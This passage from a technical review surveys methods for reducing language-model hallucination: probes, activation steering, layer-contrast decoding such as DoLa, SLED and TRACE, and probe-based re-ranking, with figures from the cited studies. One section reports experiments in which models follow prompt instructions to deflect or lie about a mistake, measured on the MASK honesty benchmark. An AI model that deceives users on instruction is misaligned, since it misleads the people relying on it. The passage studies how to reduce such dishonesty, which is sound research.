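Still, an exact zero is hard to explain. If the push was too weak to change any answers, the models would have repeated their errors under greedy decoding. But Roy and colleagues also found a correction rate of zero when they sampled answers at temperature 0.7. Sampling alone normally corrects some wrong answers, as when Orgad and colleagues' model gave the correct answer, Blaenavon, once in 30 attempts. A push strong enough to ruin the text, as in Simhi and colleagues' residual-stream trial, would explain both zeros, but then the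 experiment would not show whether the direction is causal. The code or the scoring could also be faulty. Roy and colleagues don't report the number of answers that changed, the break rate, or results for a random direction, all of which would help distinguish these explanations.

Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. In the text, a baseline using the model's output probabilities beats the probe by 0.157 in AUROC for Pythia-6.9B and by 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the results table, the gaps are 0.101 and 0.081. The best model's accuracy is 61% in one place and 64.1% in another.

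When steering appears to have no effect, that result can be real. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steers along a direction that predicts how errors spread through a model's written reasoning. In one type of case, none of 726 attempts changed the type of behaviour, which puts the true rate below about 0.4%. That experiment included four random directions, and the probe's direction did no better. Steering along eight directions at once, at high strength, changed 14 of 57 cases of another type. These figures measure changes in broad types of behaviour, not whether a factual answer matches a reference.

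Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of intervention, a single push in one layer. Their result is a reason not to rely on that intervention, but Simhi and colleagues' version of ITI did correct some recall failures on TriviaQA, which Roy and colleagues also used as their source of questions.

### Wrong solutions in mathematics

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four ways of using one signal, a probe's prediction of whether a model's final answer is wrong. They asked models to solve problems step by step from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of each solution. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on 200 new problems, compared with 0.82 for self-consistency over five attempts and 0.72 for P(True). After the first step of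 a solution, a probe already had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the words of that step had 0.59.

The 0.95 figure comes from one model, and the same method gave 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the 0.95 may also reflect how hard each problem is. To check this, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and looked at the problems that had both right and wrong solutions, of which there were 18 for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe's average error score on these was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, a separation of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.65. For Qwen2.5-14B, the separation was 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

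Some errors may also be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the highest probe scores but solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model. The limit of 512 tokens per solution may be one cause, since a solution cut off before the answer counts as wrong.

The first intervention was steering. Yuan and colleagues scaled the probe's weights to length 1, giving a direction ŵ, and changed the hidden state h during generation:

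h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

With α = 1, this removes the hidden state's component along ŵ, and larger values reverse that component. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 56% at best and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8. These are net figures, so steering may have corrected many answers while introducing almost as many new errors. The researchers did not test a random direction for comparison. They also steered along the probe's weights, which Li and colleagues had found much less effective than steering along the difference of averages.

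In the second test, the model wrote up to 12 solutions to each problem and the probe chose the one with the lowest error score.

| Accuracy with 12 solutions | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 60% | 70% |
| Random choice | 56% | 72% |
| Choice by probe | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Oracle | 88% | 91% |

The right answer was usually among the 12, but the probe did little better than picking at random, and worse than taking the most common answer. We would expect this from a probe that mainly detects hard problems.

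The third intervention was retrying. When Yuan and colleagues asked both models to review and correct every solution, each model's accuracy fell by three points. Letting the probe choose the better of two attempts left accuracy unchanged. When the models reviewed only the solutions known to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point, so they repaired roughly one wrong solution in 30 or 40. Better error detection would not have helped much here, because the models could seldom fix the errors pointed out to them.

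The last intervention was activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. For problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, Yuan and colleagues mixed hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. Fully replacing the new attempt's states cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and mixing the two sets of states equally cut it to zero. They treat this as the strongest evidence that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

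Patching is a poor test of that claim, though. A hidden state carries information about the wording, the position in the text and the current step, along with any error signal. Two solutions to the same problem differ in all of these, so combining them can produce nonsense whether or not the error signal is causal. When the researchers subtracted only the error direction in the same experiment, the 3B model's accuracy stayed between 61% and 65%, and the 7B model's rose from 33% to 47%. The 7B gain goes against their conclusion, but it is probably only two extra right answers, since all the 7B results in this test match whole numbers of problems out of 15.

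One of their examples suggests why steering rarely repairs a solution. The task is to calculate how much milk a farmer's 52 cows give in a week if each gives five litres a day. The model correctly found 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The probe rated the solution 93% likely to be wrong. The model almost certainly encodes the fact that a week has seven days, but subtracting a general error signal does not identify the multiplication as the faulty step or replace the 30 with a 7.

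### When the right answer is in the prompt

Steering has produced much larger effects when the model does not have to recall or calculate anything. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page, and the researchers counted any other action as a hallucination. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, the model tried to type into a search box that the page did not have, when it could have clicked "Shop". Of the 2,071 actions in the data, 32.6% were hallucinations.

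A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of valid actions would rise from about 67% to 90%. The study defines a hallucination as an action missing from the list, so a corrected action exists on the page but may still be the wrong one for finding a car.

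Cruder interventions in the same model did much worse. The best of many attempts to strengthen some attention heads and weaken some feed-forward parts corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Another attempt corrected 5.9% and broke 27.6%. The probe's direction is therefore a good candidate for a cause of the invented actions, but Aghzal and colleagues found that it lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. The direction seems to depend partly on the list's format, so a developer would have to test it again after every change to the prompt.

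Summaries are a similar case, because the facts are in the article. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect sentences that a supplied text contradicts or does not support. An observer model reads the text and a continuation, whichever system wrote them. The probe was almost perfect on news summaries, although most of the false examples were details that GPT-4.1 had made up on request. It was less accurate on stories with a purely logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut.

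The researchers tested whether the direction causally affected hallucination by adding it once to Gemma-2-2B's hidden state as the model began to summarise a news article. They generated 128 summaries at each steering strength, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each contained anything the article did not support. With the strongest steering towards hallucination, 86% of summaries contained unsupported content. With the strongest steering away from it, 35% did, but 84% of the summaries were now repetitive.

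A repetitive summary makes few claims, so it has few chances to make a false one. This problem was foreseeable, because when O'Neill and colleagues ran a probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were consistently repetitive. Steering along the direction clearly affects how much a model invents, particularly when steering towards invention, but the test did not include a random direction to show how much any strong push would change the output. The experiment does not show that steering is a usable way to make summaries more faithful.

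### Honesty is not the same as knowledge

A model can also write something false because it is following an instruction in the prompt. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B against such instructions in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They derived the steering direction from 50 scenarios in which a user asks the model about a mistake made by the character it is playing, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Each scenario has two versions, which in the honesty tests differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Both versions describe the mistake, so the model has all the facts it needs.

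One of their methods adds the same vector at every token. The other two leave a token alone if its hidden state already lies on the honest side of a boundary m. If it does not, the target method moves the state to a fixed point s on the honest side:

h′ = h + (s − h·v)v

Here v is the honesty direction, scaled to length 1. The mirror method reflects the state across the boundary instead, so states far on the dishonest side move furthest:

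h′ = h + 2α(m − h·v)v

The researchers tested all three on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honest answers on MASK | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82% |
| Same vector at every token | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target method | 81.2% | 66% |
| Mirror method | 75.5% | 79% |

The target method cut dishonest answers by 60%, from 46.4% to 18.8%, meaning the steered model contradicted itself less often. But it also lowered the score by 16 points on MMLU, where the model has to know the right answer. According to Herbster and colleagues, ordinary questions fell on the dishonest side of the boundary in this model, so the method steered them unnecessarily. The mirror method improved honesty less but lowered the MMLU score by only about three points.

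Most of the effect seems to come from weakening the instruction to lie. In the researchers' own tests, the target method raised the average honesty score from 24 to 77 out of 100 when it steered all tokens, including prompt tokens, but only to 42 when it steered answer tokens alone. With the honest instruction and no steering, the score was 93.

Something similar happens when a model can either answer or decline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested small models on 784 questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Pushing its hidden state along a refusal direction just before the first word changed the openings of most wrong answers to those of refusals, usually beginning with "As". Only about a third of these became actual refusals, and the rest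 went on to give an answer. Forcing the same opening without changing the hidden states also produced a refusal about a third of the time.

Kazei also steered the model the opposite way, toward answering. Refusals mostly became wrong answers, while correct answers stayed correct. The direction controlled whether the model attempted an answer but did not supply facts it lacked.

The arithmetic of steering helps explain the difference. Suppose the vector v enters at the last layer with strength α. The right token's lead over the wrong one then becomes

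(z_right − z_wrong) + α(w_right − w_wrong)·v

where z is a token's logit before steering and w is its column in the output matrix. To make a model decline, the right token is "As" or something like it for every question, so one vector can work for all of them. For factual questions, the right token might be "polar" for one and "Blaen" for the next. A vector that favours "polar" helps with the animal of Greenland and is useless for towns in Wales.

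Steering in an earlier layer is more flexible because the later layers combine the added vector with what the network has computed from the question. A fixed vector can then strengthen the influence of a recalled fact, which may be how Simhi and colleagues corrected some recall failures. It can also weaken the effect of an instruction to lie, or make the model attend more to a list of available actions. In each case, the information specific to the question comes from the prompt or the model's weights, and the vector only changes how the model uses it.

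*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrects a large share of errors across 16 models and seven languages. This hint reveals part of the answer, so some of the corrections may be good guesses. But the result also suggests that many models can finish an answer they fail to start, much as in Yeom and colleagues' commitment failures. A fixed steering vector can't supply the first token, because that token is different for each question.

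## Choosing tokens by comparing layers

Methods that compare how different layers score the next token can make a different correction at each step, unlike a fixed steering vector. They don't need a trained probe because they use the change in a token's score from layer to layer as their signal.

Any layer can supply such scores. Hidden states have the same length throughout the network, so the output matrix, which normally converts only the last one into logits, can convert the others too:

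z_l(v) = w_v · norm(h_l)

Here w_v is the matrix's column for token v, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. Softmax turns these logits into p_l, the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer *l*. This method, called an early exit or the logit lens, often gives sensible predictions because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. But training directly corrects only the last layer's predictions, so earlier readouts are less reliable. Some models also use the same token vectors for input and output, so a readout before their first layer mostly returns the current input token.

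### DoLa

The best-known method is *DoLa* (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), from Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023). Their example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible word in every layer, so its probability changes little, while the probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, rises in the later layers. They attribute this rise to factual knowledge that those layers add. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability rises in the later layers, and it takes four steps to choose each new token.

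1. Read out the predictions of the last layer, N, and of a set of earlier layers.
2. Find the earlier layer, M, whose prediction differs most from the last layer's. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint.
3. Discard every token whose last-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token, then apply softmax to the scores:

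s(v) = log p_N(v) − log p_M(v)

Suppose the last layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.45 and Olympia 0.40, and the earlier layer gives them 0.30 and 0.10. Greedy decoding outputs "Seattle". DoLa's scores are log(0.45/0.30) = 0.41 for Seattle and log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 for Olympia, so it outputs "Olympia".

Now suppose the probability of another wrong city, Tacoma, rises from 0.005 to 0.05. Tacoma passes the third step's cut-off of 0.045, and its score is log 10 = 2.30. DoLa would choose "Tacoma", although the last layer gave it only 5%. The rule works only if the right token's probability grows by a larger factor than that of every plausible wrong token. It also can't recover an answer that falls below the cut-off.

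Chuang and colleagues chose the earlier layer separately for each token because some predictions settle later than others. When LLaMA-7B named the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle. They also ran the model on text with marked names, and the layer that differed most from the last was layer 20 or later for 59% of the tokens in names and 22% of other tokens. This shows that predictions about names change late, but it doesn't show whether they change towards the right name.

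### Gains on the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA on TruthfulQA, using fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 as judges. Each cell gives the result without DoLa, then with it.

| Model | True and informative | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9% to 40.8% | 30.4% to 42.1% | 96.3% to 98.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4% to 44.6% | 38.8% to 48.8% | 93.6% to 94.9% |
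| LLaMA-33B | 31.7% to 49.1% | 62.5% to 56.4% | 69.0% to 92.4% |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8% to 49.2% | 50.2% to 54.3% | 84.5% to 94.7% |

DoLa corrected some answers. The 33B model had dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776, and with DoLa it gave August 2. But that model also had the largest gain in the first column even though its share of true answers fell. DoLa reduced its "I have no comment" replies, which count as true but uninformative, from 38% of the questions to 8%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model had no comment without DoLa, but with DoLa it answered that they make it more difficult to hide.

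Dividing the first column by the last gives the share of informative answers that were true. With DoLa, that share rose from 46% to 53% for the 33B model and from 28% to 42% for the 7B model. Much of the 33B model's overall gain, however, came from answering more often.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. They ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR, where a model must pick the correct continuation of a passage from four options, and from 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. DoLa lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, on the news part of FACTOR from 41% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a small model's layers don't differ enough for a contrast to help.

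### Tests on other models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models after correcting a problem with the scoring. Chuang and colleagues had left out the final softmax on the TruthfulQA questions because the results were better without it. But the raw scores are not log-probabilities, and adding them up over an answer can favour or penalise long answers. Leaving out the softmax most affected the measure of how much probability a model gives to all the true answers together. On this measure, LLaMA-7B scored 41% without DoLa, 64% with DoLa and raw scores, and 52% with DoLa and the softmax, so about half the apparent gain came from the scoring.

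The results below use the corrected scoring. The TruthfulQA column shows how often the model ranked the one true answer first.

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% to 32% | 58% to 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% to 26% | 51% to 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% to 29% | 72% to 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% to 32% | 76% to 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% to 32% | 76% to 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% to 25% | 67% to 67% |
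| Qwen 2 7B | 39% to 37% | 69% to 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% to 34% | 83% to 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% to 35% | 85% to 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% to 39% | 82% to 82% |

Only Llama 1, the model family on which Chuang and colleagues developed the method, improved clearly on both tests. These are the best results from the range of settings that Da Silva and colleagues tried, so every one of those settings made Qwen 2 72B do worse on TruthfulQA.

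To find out why, they tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, much like the one-layer jump that Rana found. An early readout then gives little information about which token is right, and noise in it can decide the outcome. If the early layer gives one token a probability of 0.0001 and another 0.0002, the comparison favors the first by log 2, which is enough to overturn a lead of almost two to one for the second token in the last layer.

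DoLa did better when models wrote their own answers. In *SLED*, which introduces a rival method, Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024) found that DoLa raised the share of true and informative answers to TruthfulQA by 4 to 14 points in six Llama 2 models. But it lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.7% to 18.9%, and Mixtral-8×7B's FACTOR score from 71.4% to 58.3%. Zhang and colleagues' settings may have put DoLa at a disadvantage, because they compared the last layer with all earlier ones, while Chuang and colleagues had selected a range of layers for each task. They also left out a repetition penalty that Chuang and colleagues had used on GSM8K.

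A more recent test found no benefit in written answers either. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested a reimplementation of DoLa on the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. Across seven choices of layers, 58% to 60% of the model's answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions were true and informative, compared with 61% for greedy decoding. The gap is two to six answers, so the test is better evidence of no gain than of harm. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the score on the same questions to 73%, according to the same judge model, and raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 75.6% to 81.2%.

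### SLED

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Self Logits Evolution Decoding, differs from DoLa in two ways. It uses the change from every earlier layer to the last, and it adjusts the last layer's logits instead of replacing them. For each earlier layer *n* and each leading token *v*, it computes

c_n(v) = cos(z_N − z_n, e_v − p_n)

The first vector is how the logits changed between layer *n* and the last layer. In the second, e_v is a list with 1 for token v and 0 for all others, so e_v − p_n is the direction in which training would move layer *n*'s logits if v were the right token. The cosine similarity is high when the two directions agree. SLED sets negative values to zero, squares the rest, adds them up over the layers, and scales the totals to sum to one. The result, m(v), is its estimate of the right prediction. It then changes each leading token's logit to

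z′(v) = z_N(v) − (α/τ)(p_N(v) − m(v))

where α sets the strength and τ is the temperature. A token gains if m(v) is higher than its last-layer probability.

Suppose Seattle and Olympia again have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, and m is 0.2 for Seattle and 0.6 for Olympia. With α = 2 and τ = 1, Seattle's logit falls by 0.5 and Olympia's rises by 0.4. This puts Olympia ahead, because Seattle's logit was only log(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.12 higher. With α = 0.1, Seattle stays ahead. No leading token's logit can move by more than α/τ, so SLED can't promote a token as far as DoLa promoted Tacoma. SLED still relies on the direction of change across the layers as a sign of truth.

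In one example, Llama 2 7B-Chat was asked to calculate a week's pay that included five hours of overtime at 1.2 times the usual $10. It wrote 5 × $10 = $50, leaving out the higher rate. After "10", the estimates from most of the early layers shown favoured a multiplication sign over an equals sign, and with SLED the model wrote 5 × $10 × 1.2 = $60. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google Research post, gives a factual example in which SLED favours Victoria over the better-known Vancouver as the capital of British Columbia. The post describes the method as a weighted average of the layers' predictions, but in the original paper SLED averages estimates drawn from the changes between layers.

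On the six Llama 2 models, SLED raised the share of true and informative answers to TruthfulQA by 10 to 29 points and FACTOR scores by 5 to 9 points. The gains were much smaller on the other tests. Scores rose by 0.5 to 2.3 points when models had to rank the one true TruthfulQA answer first, and by at most one point on StrategyQA and GSM8K. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 models gained more than three points on the ranking test, with the 70B version rising from 44.8% to 48.4%. Rashtchian and Juan, who helped develop SLED, report improvements of up to 16% on two datasets with newer models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS.

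SLED's settings don't carry over automatically. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) updated the method for newer models and searched for new settings on GSM8K. In one of its StrategyQA examples, the question is whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. With both greedy decoding and SLED, the model correctly wrote that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but then concluded that Blue could not participate, leaving out the fact that he has a disability.

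Other methods follow the trend across layers. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to the logits across layers and reports improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 8.1% on StrategyQA. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier methods often assume the last layer is the most reliable. It extends the probabilities of important tokens beyond that layer before contrasting layers.

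### When the last layers introduce the error

Sometimes the wrong answer is the one that gains support in the later layers. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) gives an example from TruthfulQA about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. The true answer is that Chinese zodiac signs are not correlated with personality. In all 15 models tested, this answer gained support at an earlier layer, but a stereotype such as "cunning" scored higher at the last layer. A rule that favours answers whose support grows in later layers would strengthen this error.

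TRACE looks for the most trustworthy layer instead of always favouring the last. It needs a list of possible answers, and scores each one at every layer by the average log-probability of its tokens. When there are several answers and the layers rank them in different ways, it finds the layer with the clearest winner, measured by

D = margin / (entropy + 0.1)

The margin is the best answer's lead over the second best, and the entropy is computed from the layer's probabilities for the listed answers. TRACE uses that layer's answer only if the last layer is uncertain and a layer in the second half of the network is much more decisive. In the zodiac example, this recovered the true answer in 12 of the 15 models.

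When there are only two answers, TRACE uses one of two other rules, depending on a ratio calculated from the model's weights. In nine of the models, it combines the last layer's scores with scores from several layers, which can change the preferred answer. In the other six, it uses a readout from before the first layer whenever the last layer assigns low confidence to both answers.

With one group of settings, TRACE improved results for all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12.3 points. The average gain was 6.7 points on TruthfulQA and higher on the other two benchmarks, which are parts of the hallucination benchmark HaluEval. In these, the model chooses between two answers or two summaries. On the summaries, 13 of the 15 models scored below 50% before correction, which is worse than guessing. Gemma-3-1B rose from 30.2% to 77.4%, but reversing all its original choices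 would have given 69.8%.

The fallback rule raises a further doubt because it reads the hidden state before the first layer, which contains only the current token, so the readout cannot take the question into account. Yet this rule alone raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on the HaluEval questions by 8.4 points. The gain probably comes from differences in wording between the right and wrong answers. At least one published example also seems to be mislabeled, with "yes" counted as the truthful answer to whether the Paloma and the gin and tonic are both made with tequila.

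The test included several reasoning models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4-Reasoning, and their TruthfulQA scores rose by 5 to 13 points. But TRACE scored the listed answers without letting the models reason first, so these results don't show how TRACE would work in normal use. Ranade also did not run DoLa or SLED on the same models.

### Speed and repetition

Reading out more layers takes longer because each readout multiplies a hidden state by the whole output matrix. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa took 1–8% longer per token than greedy decoding when it read every second layer within a limited range. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used all the layers, DoLa took 27–65% longer and SLED at least 29–67% longer. Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED takes about 4% longer than DoLa. TRACE took 1.3 to 3.4 times as long as ordinary scoring.

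DoLa also tends to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. Chuang and colleagues counter this with a repetition penalty of 1.2 (1 means no penalty), which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Without a penalty, Llama 2 13B's repetition rate for four-token sequences on StrategyQA was 7.6% with DoLa and 3.7% with SLED. A penalty of 1.2 raised DoLa's accuracy from 65.6% to 67.2% but lowered SLED's from 66.8% to 60.9%. SLED did best at 1.02, with 69.4%, so a developer who switches methods has to retune the penalty.

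## Choosing among sampled answers with a probe

Re-ranking samples N answers from the model and returns the one a probe scores highest. Unlike steering and layer comparison, it doesn't change how the model generates text. The probe uses hidden states already computed during generation, so scoring adds almost no compute. Nearly all the extra compute goes to generating N answers instead of one.

The probe has to beat greedy decoding, which needs no extra samples. It also has to beat majority voting and choosing the answer with the highest token probability, which add almost no computation once the samples exist. No selector can do better than the oracle, which returns a right answer whenever the samples contain one. Results so far are mixed. Orgad and colleagues' probe beat voting by four points in one model and lost to it by three in another, and Yuan and colleagues' probe did little better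 than a random pick in mathematics.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The most thorough test on factual recall comes from *Inside-Out*, which begins by defining knowledge as an ability to rank. Take one question and collect its distinct correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. For a given way of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of the fact is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

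A model knows a fact perfectly according to that score if K = 1. K is almost the same as within-question AUROC, except that it counts each distinct answer once, however often the model gave it, and counts a tie as a failure. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge external if the score uses only token probabilities and internal if it uses hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge when its internal K is clearly higher than its best external K.

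In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

| Answer | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
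| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although its highest score is only 0.465. A system that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject all of them, but re-ranking depends only on their order. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added it to the list. Without that addition, the probe would have chosen "Volvo", which the model did write.

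The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each generated 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1, and a larger model compared these with the reference answer. The probe's K was higher than the best external K for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best of the external scores, so models can often recognise a correct answer that they are unlikely to generate.

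Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. They chose questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, then sampled at temperature 2 until they got a wrong answer. If the right and wrong answers had come from different questions, the probe could have learned which questions the model can answer. However, every correct example was a greedy answer that matched the reference text exactly, and every wrong one was a high-temperature sample, so the probe may have learned to favour names written in their standard form. It didn't simply reproduce the model's answer probabilities, since it ranked "BMW", by far the model's most likely answer to the Volvo question, fifth out of six.

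The researchers then used the probe to select one of the 1,000 answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest token probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
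| Oracle | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

On average, the probe gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding and 1.4 over token probability. The comparison omits P(True), the strongest external score in the ranking test, so it doesn't show whether a probe selects answers better than the model does when asked to check each one.

Gemma had the most hidden knowledge but gained the least from the probe, one point. K is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher, so it can be high even when the top-ranked answer is wrong. If a question has one right answer and 50 wrong ones, and the probe ranks a single wrong answer above the right one, K is still 0.98, but the system returns the wrong answer.

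### Answers the model never writes and answers the probe misses

In this study, the samples included a correct answer for about 44 of every 100 questions. The probe selected a correct answer for 24 of those questions and missed it for 20. For the other 56, none of the sampled answers were correct.

More samples help only slowly. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples is

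1 − (1 − p)^N

An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten samples and a 63% chance in 100. An answer with a probability of 0.01% has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. Later samples mostly repeat earlier answers. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers collected.

Adding the true answer to the list raised the probe's accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%. The probe would therefore have picked the right answer on about eight more questions in 100 if the model had written it. A better probe can't recover these answers, but Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that a different prompt or step-by-step reasoning might lead the model to produce them.

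The 20 questions on which the probe missed a right answer seem more promising to work on because the answer is already among the samples, but some of those answers may be lucky guesses. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model making 1,000 attempts will sometimes produce the right name by chance. When it does, its hidden states may contain no sign that the answer is correct. The oracle therefore overstates what even an excellent probe could achieve, and the overstatement grows with the number of samples.

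### Why a good detector can be a poor selector

A probe may have a high AUROC and still be useless for choosing between answers. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On question A, nine answers are right, and the probe gives all ten a score of 0.9. On question B, one answer is right, and the probe gives all ten a score of 0.1. Over both questions there are ten right and ten wrong answers, which make 100 pairs:

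- 81 pairs match a right answer to A with a wrong answer to B, and the probe ranks all of them correctly.
- 18 pairs come from a single question. They are all ties, which count as half, so they contribute 9.
- One pair matches the right answer to B with the wrong answer to A, and the probe gets it wrong.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each question it is 0.5, and choosing by probe is the same as choosing at random.

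In a test of realistic size, pairs from the same question hardly affect the usual figure. If *w* is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, then

AUROC = w × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across questions)

In the example, *w* is 0.18. With 1,000 questions, each with five right and five wrong answers, *w* is 0.001. A probe that ranked every right answer below every wrong answer to the same question would then lose only 0.001 in pooled AUROC compared with one that ranked them all correctly. Researchers therefore have to measure within-question AUROC separately to know whether a probe can pick out right answers to a given question.

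Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a probe to choose among sampled answers from two models that reason before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state at the last token after the reasoning and before the answer. They calculated AUROC from ten answers per question, then used the probe to choose from 32. The last three columns show the percentage of questions Qwen answered correctly.

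| Qwen3-14B | Overall AUROC | Within-question AUROC: probe | Within-question AUROC: answer frequency | Probe | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

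Over all four sets, Qwen's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for the probe and 0.637 for answer frequency. For Ministral, answer frequency had the higher AUROC (0.669, compared with 0.637 for the probe), and voting beat the probe on three of the four sets, though by no more than about a point. When the number of sampled answers on TriviaQA rose from 16 to 32, the oracle improved from 86.0% to 87.9% for Qwen, but the probe stayed at 77.8%.

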